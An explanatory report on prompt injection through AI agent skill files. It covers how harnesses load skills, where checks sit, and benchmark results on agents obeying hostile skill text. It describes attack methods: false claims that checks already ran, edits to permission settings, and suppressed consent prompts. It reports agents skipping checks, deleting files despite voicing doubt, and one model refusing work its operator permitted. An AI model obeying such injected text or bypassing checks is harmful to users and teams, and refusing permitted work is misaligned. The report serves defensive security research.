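# Prompt injection from already loaded agent skills, and whether a loading gate can stop a model from skipping checks

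## How an agent loads skills and where its actions are checked

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as those for reading files, running commands and sending messages, until it has a result. People extend agents with skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts for one kind of work, such as filling in PDF forms or releasing a new version of a website. When the agent uses a skill, the skill's text is added to everything else the model reads, and the model generally follows it, as intended. The skill's author therefore has some influence over what the model does for the rest of the session, including whether it makes the checks it should.

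Prompt injection is the hostile use of that influence. Someone without authority over the agent writes text that the model follows as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model, for instance into a company's customer-service chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text into a web page, an email or a file and waits for someone else's agent to read it. An attack through a skill is indirect, since a stranger wrote the file. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats injection through skills as harder to deal with than ordinary indirect injection, because an agent reads a web page for information but a skill for instructions.

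One proposed defence is a loading gate, in which ordinary software, not the model, decides whether a skill may load. Whether such a gate keeps the model from skipping its other checks depends on what the software leaves to the model.

### One tool call from start to finish

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program. The software around it does those things, and the usual word for that software is the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* applies the term to the layer that provides the tools and manages the context, meaning all the text the model reads when it produces its next output. (Anthropic is the company behind the Claude models, and Claude Code is its coding agent.)

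*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the clearest public account of the loop between the harness and the model, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Its example is a user who wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools with the format for calling each, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

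The model outputs a tool call, a short structured piece of text that gives the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is the shell, and the argument is a command that prints the README file. Nothing has happened on the user's machine yet. The harness reads the tool call, runs the command, adds the call and the command's output to the end of the prompt, and sends the full prompt back to the model. The model may then make another tool call, and the cycle repeats until it produces a message for the user instead. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

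The model's output is therefore only a request, and the harness can refuse it before execution. Enforcement in agents depends on what the harness does at that point.

Codex also sends the full history with each request, so each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one. Text that enters early in a conversation is therefore still in the model's input before every later action. The harness compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter version, only when the conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read at once.

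### What a skill contains

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. According to Li and colleagues, several dozen products have since adopted the format, including Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and community marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of skills.

The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The body follows the header and contains the instructions, which can take any form. Optional subfolders hold scripts the agent can run, reference documents it can consult, and assets such as templates. The header may also include an allowed-tools field, which lists tools the skill may use without further approval. According to the standard,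 this field is experimental and support for it varies.

The format leaves most security questions open. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, on Anthropic's hosted service, but can run with the user's full privileges under Claude Code on a laptop. A claim about what a skill can do therefore nearly always applies to only one harness in one configuration.

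### Installation, listing, activation

A skill reaches the model in three stages. The first is installation, which places the skill's folder on disk but puts none of its text in the model's context. The user may have copied the folder from a registry, but a skill can also arrive without the user choosing to install it. Claude Code and Codex both look for skills inside the project the user is working on, so anyone who downloads a stranger's code repository may get the stranger's skills with it. Claude Code also monitors its skill folders, so a skill added or edited during a session usually takes effect without a restart.

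The next step is listing, which Agent Skills calls "discovery". At the start of a session, the harness puts the name and description of each available skill into the context so that the model can request it. In Claude Code, this list may take up to 1% of the model's context window, the most text the model can read at once. If the list is too long, the harness keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with those of the skills the user invokes least. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, but each entry also includes the file path, and the cap is roughly 2%. Codex shortens descriptions first and may then omit some skills, with a warning to the user. The list is part of the prompt, so it goes to the model with each request.

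Text written by a stranger can thus enter the context before anyone has used the skill it belongs to. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, planted an instruction in a presentation-editing skill for Claude Code and found that it made no difference whether the instruction was in the description or the body.

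When a skill is activated, the full body of SKILL.md enters the context. The user can activate a skill by typing its name, or the model can do so when the description seems to fit the task. In Claude Code, before the model reads the file, the harness runs any shell commands marked for execution and replaces them with their output. The resulting text enters the conversation as a single message and stays for the rest of the session. The harness does not reread the file on later turns, so deleting the file after it has loaded would not remove its text from the context.

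Loaded skills mostly survive compaction. After summarising a long conversation, Claude Code reattaches the most recent copy of each activated skill, up to the first 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The skills share a limit of 25,000 tokens, which the harness fills starting with the most recently used skill, so older ones can be dropped. Any tools that a skill's header pre-approves lose that approval as soon as the user sends the next message, but the skill can still instruct the model.

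OpenAI says the model in Codex reads all of SKILL.md once it selects a skill, but doesn't specify how long the text stays in the history. According to Bolin's account of the agent loop, it should stay until compaction. It is hard for users to tell what happens to the text after that, because the shortened history includes an encrypted item that carries over the model's understanding of the conversation.

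Agent Skills' *Adding skills support*, a guide for people who build agents, recommends exempting skill text from context pruning, because an agent that loses its instructions halfway through a job performs worse without any visible error. The exemption also keeps any hostile instructions in that text in the agent's context.

A skill's reference files and scripts enter the context only if the model opens them, usually because the body of the skill points to them. Claude Code can also run a skill in a subagent, a separate session with its own context. The main conversation then receives the subagent's result but not the skill's instructions.

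### Four places for a check

A check can run when a skill is installed, when it is activated, before each action, or afterwards on the log. At each point, it matters a great deal whether the model or the harness runs the check.

The registry, the harness or the user could check a skill at installation, but often nobody does. Li and colleagues report that the major community marketplaces do not require a security review. The Agent Skills guide suggests that a harness load a project's skills only if the user has marked the project folder as trusted, but leaves the decision to the builder. Claude Code shows a trust dialog, and the tool approvals in a project's skills have no effect until the user accepts it. The software enforces the user's decision, which is mostly about a whole folder rather than a particular skill. The model becomes involved when a user asks the agent to fetch a skill. Codex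 users, for example, can prompt its installer to download skills from other repositories, and any inspection beforehand is then presumably up to the model unless other software does it.

The guide notes that most implementations rely on the model's own judgment to decide when to activate a skill. The model judges whether the skill suits the task, but nothing in the standard has it check who wrote the skill or whether anyone has examined it. Models also vary widely in how often they load a relevant skill. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu et al., 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each with a matching skill shown to the model only by name, description and path. Models loaded the skill in 32% to 97% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it ran in Claude Code or Codex.

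In the simplest design, the model opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool, and the harness handles this like any other file read. A builder can instead provide a dedicated tool for loading skills, which gives the harness a place to enforce permissions or ask the user for consent. Claude Code has such a tool, and its users can write rules that allow or deny particular skills. These rules are a limited gate because they match a skill's name and don't check its contents.

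The harness is responsible for checks before each action. When the model requests a tool call, Claude Code first runs any hooks, which are scripts that the user or an organisation has set up to inspect calls. It then compares the call with rules that deny it, require asking the user, or allow it. Anthropic states that Claude Code enforces these rules and that instructions in the prompt cannot change what they permit. The protection they give depends on the mode. In Manual mode the harness asks the user about many calls, in auto mode a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, and a bypass mode skips the permission prompts. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, Codex has one setting that limits what the agent can access, which the operating system enforces, and another that determines when it has to ask.

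Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and Bolin writes that tools from other providers must supply their own safeguards. The prompt that Codex assembles also includes instructions on when the model should ask the user's permission for a command, so some permission requests depend on the model. Any procedure that exists only as text in a skill also depends on the model to follow it. If a skill requires a test before a release, the harness can't enforce that requirement unless somebody has also written it as a rule or a hook.

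Han and colleagues tested how well agents follow such written procedures when no attacker is present. In runs where the model loaded the skill, the best combination of model and harness met about 64% of the prescribed requirements, weighted by importance. This figure averages over many kinds of steps, from choice of tool to order of work, so it doesn't show how often models skip safety checks in particular. Still, it is a low baseline for a control that is only a written instruction.

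The remaining place to check the agent's actions is the log. The harness is the obvious component to write it because every tool call passes through the harness, and a person or another program can review the log later. The Agent Skills guide mentions tracking activations "for analytics" as one advantage of a dedicated loading tool, but does not propose comparing the record with what the agent should have done. Such a check can find a skipped step but happens too late to prevent it.

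### The meeting-notes, deploy and charts skills

Suppose a user works with one agent for a day. In the morning, the agent activates a "meeting-notes" skill from a public registry to write up a discussion. The user's own team wrote a second skill, "deploy", to release new versions of their software. It requires a release check and the user's consent before each release. In the afternoon, the user asks the agent to load a third skill, "charts", which nobody has examined.

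The meeting-notes skill includes a statement that all checks have already been done. The statement is false, and neither the user nor the team gave its author, a stranger on a public registry, any authority over what the agent may load or release.

If the agent is Claude Code, the meeting-notes text has been in the context since the morning as one message among many. Any tool approvals that came with it lapsed when the user next wrote something, but the text remains. It is still in the context when the model considers whether to inspect the charts skill before loading it, and when the model reads in the deploy skill that it must run a release check and ask for consent. A harness rule that denies the charts skill by name would still apply, because the harness matches the requested name against the rule regardless of what is in the meeting-notes text. No comparable rule protects the release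 check as long as it exists only in the text of the deploy skill.

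## How text from a loaded skill can lead a model to skip a check

The false statement in the meeting-notes skill threatens the team's release check only if three conditions hold. The attacker's text must already be in the model's context, the model must treat it as an instruction or as evidence, and the check must depend on something the model does, such as starting the check, reading its result or leaving its settings alone.

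The words "or as evidence" matter because the statement in the meeting-notes skill is a claim that all checks have been done, not an order. A model that accepts the claim may conclude that another check is unnecessary, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it. Models also have to rely on claims like this in honest skills. If the deploy skill states which folder holds the release check, the model has to rely on that statement to do the job.

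Because of the third condition, the same text can succeed in one setup and fail in another. The meeting-notes text can defeat a release check that exists only in the deploy skill. When the harness runs the check before every release command, the text can defeat it only if the agent can edit the harness's configuration.

### Three ways the check can fail

In the simplest case, the model never calls the check. It loads the charts skill without looking through its files, or releases the software without running the release check or asking the user. This is probably the easiest failure to find afterwards, because the check's entry is missing from the log.

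The model can also call the check and misread the result. Suppose the release check reports two failed tests. With the meeting-notes text in its context, the model might assume the failures are old problems that someone has already dealt with, and go ahead. It might also assume that a pass from the morning covers the version it is about to release in the afternoon. In both cases the log shows that the check ran, so a reviewer who looks only for the call will find nothing missing. An inspection of the charts skill is even more exposed to this, because it has no pass or fail beyond what the model concludes from reading the files.

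Finally, the model can change the rule that governs the check. It might delete the release check from the deploy skill's SKILL.md, or add a line to Claude Code's settings that allows the release command without a prompt. The harness then enforces the new rule just as reliably as the old one. So a check run by the harness still depends on the model if the agent can write to the file that holds the rule. Li and colleagues point out that a changed configuration affects everything the agent does later, not only the work of the skill responsible. The same goes for files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which hold standing instructions that agents read at startup. A skill that gets text into one of them can influence sessions in which nobody activates it. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) includes this kind of lasting change to an agent's behaviour among five techniques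 already in use in real skills. (VirusTotal is Google's malware-scanning service.)

### Attacks and accidents that look similar

Several other things can produce the same damage, and each has cases close to the border.

A malicious script can do harm without influencing the model's judgement. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which researchers at Cato CTRL, a security research group, built a skill that posed as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware. The script's source never entered the context, so the model had no text from it to believe or doubt. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes a less clear case among 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw. The skill, project-init, has a setup script that writes a hook into Claude Code's settings, after which every new session fetches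 and runs the attacker's code. This resembles a rule change by the model, but it falls outside the definition because the script made the change without needing to persuade the model to skip a check. It would meet the definition if the skill's text had led the model to rewrite a permission rule with its own file-editing tool.

A skill can expose a model to hostile text by sending it to a web page. Li and colleagues report that in June 2026 researchers at Air Security published a skill whose own files were harmless, but whose instructions directed the agent to an online documentation page that the researchers controlled. They put hostile text on the page after the skill had passed review. They gained control of more than 26,000 agents, and no scanner flagged the skill. This counts as an attack through a skill because the loaded skill's instructions sent the model to the page, whereas an attack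 from a page the model opened for the user's own research would not. Li and colleagues also report that, in a scan of 142,836 published skills, 17,822 relied on at least one outside source of instructions that could not be trusted to stay the same.

In a jailbreak, the user wants the model to break its rules. Li and colleagues exclude jailbreaks from their threat model as attacks on the language model itself. A user might, however, knowingly install a skill that stops the agent from asking for confirmation. The user can waive questions that exist for the user's own protection, so skipping those is not an attack. But the release check protects the whole team, and the user may have no right to waive it. If the user chose the skill to get around that check, this is a jailbreak carried out through a skill, whereas if the user didn't know the skill would have that effect, it is prompt injection.

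Attacks are hard to distinguish from honest mistakes, because models skip steps even when no attacker is present, as tests by Han and colleagues showed, and honest authors also write misleading skills. A skill might state that a test server checks every change, long after the team has shut the server down. The model then skips the check for the same reason as in an attack, and the text alone doesn't reveal what its author intended. *Trust No Skill*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared what skills declare with what they do. It attributed 81.1% of 163,754 classified mismatches to developer oversight and the rest to hostile intent, but those classifications came from rules and a language model, not from the developers. Researchers can at least run the same task with and without the text to separate its effect from the model's usual tendency to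 skip steps.

A person who approves an action can also be misled. Suppose the meeting-notes text leads the model to skip the release check, and the model then states in its consent request that the check has passed. The skipped check is an instance of the attack. The user's approval is a separate failure. The harness asked for consent and enforced the answer, but the user relied on false information.

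### Why ordinary injection defences fit skills badly

Most defences against prompt injection rely on a boundary between instructions, which come from the user or developer, and data, which the agent reads while it works. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes three kinds of defence. Some monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it has started to follow a new instruction. Some train the model to follow the user's instructions over any that appear in data. Others split the work between two models, so that the model reading untrusted text cannot choose actions.

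These methods make sense for a web page, where an instruction addressed to the agent is out of place. In a skill, nearly every line is an instruction, and the agent loaded the skill to follow those instructions. A monitor reacts to the legitimate lines as readily as to the malicious one. Training has no clear signal about which lines the model should ignore. Isolating the skill from the model that chooses actions would prevent the skill from working. Etteib and colleagues tested Attention Tracker, a monitoring-based detector, on real skills. It scored 0.564, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

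Li and colleagues contrast SKILL.md with databases, where a program can send its query and the user's input through separate channels so that the database never runs the input as part of the query. SKILL.md has a single channel, so the harness has no basis for deciding that some of its sentences aren't instructions. Methods that give different sources different levels of authority don't help much either, because the hostile sentence is already at a level the agent trusts.

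A defender can still ask whether an instruction fits the skill's purpose. Guo and colleagues consider this the main difficulty of detection, because the same action can be a normal step in one skill and an attack in another, depending on whether the advertised task justifies it. Text about checks seems to me particularly hard to judge this way.

The same sentence, "the tests have already run", may be true in a skill that a build system calls after testing and false in the meeting-notes skill. The skill's description is supposed to state its purpose, but Li and colleagues consider it too weak a specification to judge the instructions against.

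Injected passages can still sometimes be detected. Etteib and colleagues reason that an injected passage can only work if the model pays attention to it, so it should rank among the passages that draw the most attention, even when the surrounding text also consists of instructions. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the injected passage ranked in a small model's top ten for 95% of them. Deciding whether a passage was hostile was much harder. A second model that read the top-ranked passages detected 57% of the skills, with no false alarms.

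### Text in the description and text in the body

An attacker can put the text in the description or the body of SKILL.md. The description reaches the model when skills are listed, while the body reaches it only when the skill is activated. Li and colleagues stress this difference, but they class both as direct injection because the skill's author wrote the text into the file.

The model sees a skill's description from the start of the session, but sees the body only if the skill is activated. A false statement in the description of the meeting-notes skill therefore reaches the model even when the user takes no notes, whereas the same statement in the body would not. A reviewer who reads the body closely and skims the header is concentrating on the part that reaches the model less often. A loading gate that acts only at activation is also too late to block the description, so it has to decide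 before the harness lists the skill.

The description has drawbacks for the attacker because it is short, the harness may cut it, and it is the part a user is most likely to read before installing. In the body, an attacker can bury one sentence among pages of ordinary instructions. An attacker can also use both, since a description that seems to fit many tasks makes it more likely that the body will be loaded.

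### What registries contain

The best-known campaign against skill users is ClawHavoc. According to Li and colleagues, the company Koi Security disclosed it on 1 February 2026. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and can execute commands there, and anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill for it on ClawHub. In the skills' instruction files, the attackers told the agent to download and run a program as a routine setup step. The program stole browser credentials, keychain passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

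Counts of the malicious skills in the campaign vary. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports more than 300. Li and colleagues cite Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team that had counted at least 1,184 from twelve accounts by 5 February. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for over 800 in March, or roughly 20% of ClawHub. These organisations counted at different times while the registry was changing, so "more than 300" is best read as a minimum. A few accounts published most of the skills. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that a single ClawHub account published over 300 infected skills.

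ClawHavoc used text to steer agents toward an installation, but the text did not tell them to skip a check. If neither the agent nor its user would have inspected the download anyway, there was no check to skip.

Later counts from security vendors suggest that instructions have become a common means of attack. Between July and October 2026, Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components from four ecosystems, including the package registries npm and PyPI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 26% of the agent skills Ox flagged used prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile text in a tool's description), and that 44% contained instructions to send data out. None ran malicious code on installation or import. The percentages apply only to flagged skills, and without the number of skills flagged or examined, they can't be used to estimate how common such skills are.

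VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills. That figure covers every skill analysed, not just those found to be malicious, and submitted skills are not a random sample of any registry. All these companies sell or run security services, so they have some interest in the threat appearing large. Their counts may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for counts with a clear denominator and some form of confirmation.

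Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched two registries for suspicious patterns, ran 4,287 candidates in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait, and manually reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously. *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven registries. The table also includes Etteib and colleagues' scan of three marketplaces and Unit 42's scan of the OpenClaw registry.

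| Study | Skills examined | Result | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 malicious | 0.16% | Behaviour in a sandbox, then two reviewers |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 131 malicious | 0.10% | Two reviewers, 359 flagged skills |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 malicious | 0.3% | Manual review of 620 flagged skills |
| Unit 42 | 49,943 | 2,490 with multi-stage attack chains | 5.0% | Automatic classification, not confirmed |

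The confirmed shares are all well below 1%. Unit 42's figure is far higher, partly because it counts candidates for review and perhaps also because it covers only the registry that ClawHavoc had hit. The confirmed figures are more likely too low than too high. When Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of candidates that had passed the sandbox test, 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds allowed.

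Even a small share of malicious skills can account for many installations. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that Zenity Labs, another security vendor, found on the registry skills.sh. The attackers cloned existing skills, waited for downloads to build up and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of skills reached more than 1.7 million installs, though that total can include many installs by the same user.

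### Whether real skills switch off later checks

Most of the confirmed cases involve theft. Of the 703 skills Guo and colleagues collected, 86.3% used a fake prerequisite like the one in ClawHavoc, and only 12 (1.7%) targeted the agent's own goals, identity or instructions. Among the 82 disguised malicious skills Etteib and colleagues confirmed, 35 stole credentials, 34 installed malware and 4 bypassed a sandbox or other safety controls.

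Still, some real skills do interfere with checks, and the clearest examples come from Liu and colleagues. An email skill instructed the agent to copy messages to the attacker without asking the user's permission or mentioning it. A Slack skill banned the tool the agent uses to ask the user questions. That ban may outlast the Slack task, because the text stays in the context. Plan Refine and two other skills abused an option that turns off Claude Code's permission checks. Of the 157 malicious skills, 24 tried to override the agent's instructions or safety constraints, and 8 of those also downloaded and ran outside code.

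There is evidence of skills that suppress the request for consent, and of a few that disable permission checks for later actions. The evidence for the attack on the charts skill is weaker, because none of the cases above shows text from one skill causing an agent to omit its inspection of another, or to skip a release check that a different skill requires. In the email case, the suppressed question was about a theft that the same skill was carrying out. Attackers may have had little reason to go further, since they gain nothing by persuading an agent to skip an inspection that nobody has told it to do.

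The studies would also have had trouble finding such a case. Liu and colleagues sent a skill to manual review only if the sandbox recorded stolen bait credentials, unexpected network traffic, decoded hidden code or an attempt to gain higher privileges. A skill that only stopped the agent from checking other skills would have triggered none of these. Etteib and colleagues examined each skill in isolation and acknowledge that this doesn't cover attacks that span several skills. Even if a study finds text that forbids a check, showing that a model obeys it takes an experiment with the check in place.

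## Whether the model can be trusted to keep its own checks

Most experiments on hostile skills measure whether an agent carries out a harmful instruction, not whether it skips a check. They are only indirect evidence about the charts skill and the release check, but they are the best evidence on how well a model resists hostile skills.

### The case for leaving checks to the model

The model's main advantage is that it has the context. A skill might tell the agent to copy every finished document to a central server. Whether this is an ordinary backup or theft depends on whether the user's company or a stranger runs the server. A harness rule that matches commands treats both cases alike. The model has the user's request, the skill and any company policy in its context, so it at least has the information to tell them apart.

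Models also recognise some attacks without help. According to *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026), current agents resist known skill injections because they can skip unnecessary steps, inspect code before running it and reject unrelated actions. The paper then builds an attack around those habits. Developers also train each generation of models against prompt injection, and their measurements show improvement. If this continues, nobody will have to write a new rule for every new kind of attack.

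### Hostile lines in ordinary skills

In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) put hostile lines into 23 working skills for tasks such as editing documents and handling payments. Thirty of these injections told the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as delete or encrypt the user's files. The other 41 were "contextual", like the backup instruction above. Pairing the injections with ordinary user requests produced 202 test cases. They tested Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each running its own developer's models in an isolated container. A separate model then read the agent's output, files and command history to judge whether the agent had carried out the injection.

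The contextual cases ran under three conditions: no policy on the action, a policy that permitted it, and a policy that prohibited it. The policies were in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). The prohibition comes closest to a check that the model has to keep. In the backup case, for example, the policy required the agent to refer unapproved transfers to a security officer, so an agent that copied the file anyway had also skipped the referral.

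| Model | No policy | Action prohibited | Action permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 41.0% | 58.3% |
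| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 33.1% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. The paper's prose gives a higher range for the condition without a policy, 41% to 79%, which conflicts with these detailed results. With no policy, following the instruction is arguably not a mistake, since nothing told the agent that the server belonged to a stranger, so the middle column, with a prohibition, is the clearer test. The prohibition helped every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, but five of the eleven, including Gemini, still did what was prohibited in more than 40% of cases. Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate, perhaps partly because it did less overall. Without a policy, it completed 65% of the users' tasks, against 96% for Opus 4.5.

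Even for plainly harmful injections, which an agent can recognize as wrong without a policy, success rates ranged from 8.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Agents did worse when the harmful part was in a script that the skill told them to run, and the average success rate for contextual injections rose from 53.8% to 71.8%. Schmotz and colleagues found that in many of these cases the agent ran the script without reading it first. This is close to the failure feared for the charts skill, because the agent could have inspected the file and didn't.

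### Hostile files around a skill

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 adversarial cases built from 47 tasks. The user's request is harmless in each case, and the hostile material is in the skill's instructions and often also in files around it, such as helper scripts, configuration, policy notes and stored memories. Each case has its own rule-based verifier, a script that searches the resulting files and logs for one specific trace, such as leaked content in a finished document. The main results therefore don't depend on a judge model, but a verifier will miss harm that doesn't leave the trace it searches for.

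| Harness | Model | All 155 cases | 25 authorisation cases | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 64.0% | 36.1% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% | 72.0% | 31.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 68.0% | 39.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 52.0% | 38.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 48.0% | 20.6% |
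| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 44.0% | 37.4% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 32.0% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 16.0% | 40.0% |

In the 25 authorisation cases, the agent exceeds its permissions. Six of them involve a faked approval or authority, the closest match in either benchmark to the statement in the meeting-notes skill. The authorisation attacks succeeded in 49.3% of runs on average, against 19.2% for attacks that tamper with the programs the agent runs. Jin and colleagues conclude that agents are more cautious about changes to runnable code than about statements in their context. If so, agents are more vulnerable to a false claim that checks were completed than to altered code.

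Half the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.1 in Codex and a third in Claude Code, so a model's results in one harness don't apply to another. Some attacks also succeeded when the agent fully completed the user's task, so the user would have seen a normal result.

### Noticing a forged claim and acting on it

An agent that follows a hostile instruction may have missed the attack, or may have noticed it and gone ahead. Leong (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. The experiments use records in the agent's memory, not skills, but the situation is similar because the text is already in the context and claims an authority that nobody gave it.

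The agent in the main experiment manages files and has a tool that deletes them all. A forged record, written as an official notice, calls for deletion. The system prompt doesn't forbid deletion, which is only simulated. In some trials, Leong instructs the model to check its context for suspect claims before acting.

In the first version of the study, from August 2026, GPT-4.1-mini appeared to detect the forgery in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files in 99.3%. In a revision dated 20 October, Leong tells readers not to cite the first version for its headline results. He had counted detections by searching for keywords. When he repeated the experiment and kept the full responses, GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in all 150 trials, and the keyword search reported a detection in every one. Two judge models also read the responses, and there was no case in which both found that GPT-4.1-mini had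 called the claim fabricated. It had mostly repeated the instruction's words in order to deny them, concluded that the record was plausible, and deleted the files.

Leong ran a separate, fully logged experiment on ten models, with new records and two wordings of the instruction to check. The longer wording lists warning signs, includes a question about whether the claims look authentic or fabricated, and ends with an instruction to proceed with the user's request. Each cell below is out of 150 trials, except those in the last column, which are out of 300.

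| Model | Deleted, not told to check | Deleted, shorter wording | Deleted, longer wording | Voiced doubt and still deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 150 | 6 | 150 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 150 | 135 | 150 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 150 | 10 | 58 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other five models never deleted after Leong told them to check. Across all ten models, 509 deletions followed an instruction to check. In 25 of these (4.9%), both judges found that the response also called the claim forged or unverifiable. Many of the responses were identical, so the 25 cases include only 12 distinct texts. A third judge judged that the 18 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro called the record forged, while the 7 from GPT-4.1-nano said only that the model couldn't verify it.

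A model can state that a claim is forged and act on it in the same response, but this is rare. Both judges found doubt in 2,508 responses, and only 1% of those ended in deletion. Models failed far more often by examining the record and finding nothing wrong with it. Better detection would help with that, but it wouldn't guarantee a refusal, because the doubt and the tool call are both text that the model produces, and nothing in the harness makes the tool call depend on the doubt.

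Leong names Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as models that hold back after detection. For Gemini, this is true under some wordings. With the shorter wording, its responses expressed doubt in 139 trials and it deleted in none of them, but all 18 of its contradictory responses came with the longer wording. Sonnet 4.6 never deleted on the forged record, even without an instruction to check, so the check can't be credited with preventing deletion. Its responses also expressed suspicion of a harmless maintenance note in all 150 control trials. A casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority led all ten models, including Sonnet 4.6, to delete in between 71 and 150 of 150 trials. Since nothing prohibited deletion, following a polite request isn't clearly a failure, but it shows how readily the models acted on memory text they couldn't verify.

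The GPT-5.4 result seems the most important one for skills. The model deleted the files every time when left alone and never when told to check. It was able to check, but it needed a prompt to do so. Text that persuades a model that all checks have been done is aimed at keeping it from using that ability.

A smaller control experiment tested a claim of this kind. The system prompt limited the agent to reading files, and the user asked it to delete something. When the agent's memory contained an unsupported claim that its permissions had been temporarily raised, the older GPT-4.1-mini deleted in 50 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. A memory record of the same length that only gave a reason for the deletion had no effect on any of the models.

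These numbers need caution because Leong worked alone, reached the models through a gateway that left their exact versions unconfirmed, relied on judge models without a human audit, and released no data with the revision. The rates also depend on definitions. In a test of 29 models with 50 differently worded attacks, the average deletion rate was 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which deleted folders were counted. Leong also argues, independently of these figures, that a model can't establish from a piece of text whether the authority claimed in it is genuine. Nor can a model verify from text a claim that the tests have passed, which only a record kept elsewhere can confirm. Leong therefore wants a reference monitor outside the model to enforce any limits that must hold regardless of how the model behaves.

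### Instruction hierarchies

Developers have tried to make models better at weighing such claims by ranking the sources of text. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, which trains models to follow the operator's system prompt over the user, and the user over tool outputs.

Ranking instructions by source works badly for skills, because a hostile line in a skill gets the same rank as the legitimate ones, and ranking the whole skill as low as tool output would make it useless. The skill's description is a particular problem because harnesses such as Claude Code put it among the operator's instructions. When Schmotz and colleagues added a hostile sentence to the description as well as the body, the average attack success rate across three models rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, even though the system prompt prohibited the action.

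A hierarchy also helps only when instructions conflict, and the claim in the meeting-notes skill doesn't contradict the deploy skill. A model that accepts the claim can skip the release check and still appear to be following the deploy skill.

A model can also make the opposite ranking error and give the operator's instructions too little weight. When the system prompt explicitly permitted the contextual actions, Opus 4.5 carried them out in only 1.4% of cases, far less often than with no policy. In one run it set up a code repository as the user had asked, but refused to run the skill's setup script and described both the script and the operator's policy as an attack. Schmotz and colleagues suspect that vouching for the script made the model more likely to treat it as malicious. Refusing would have been right in a real attack, but this policy was genuine, so the model overruled the party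 with the most authority.

### Warnings and detectors

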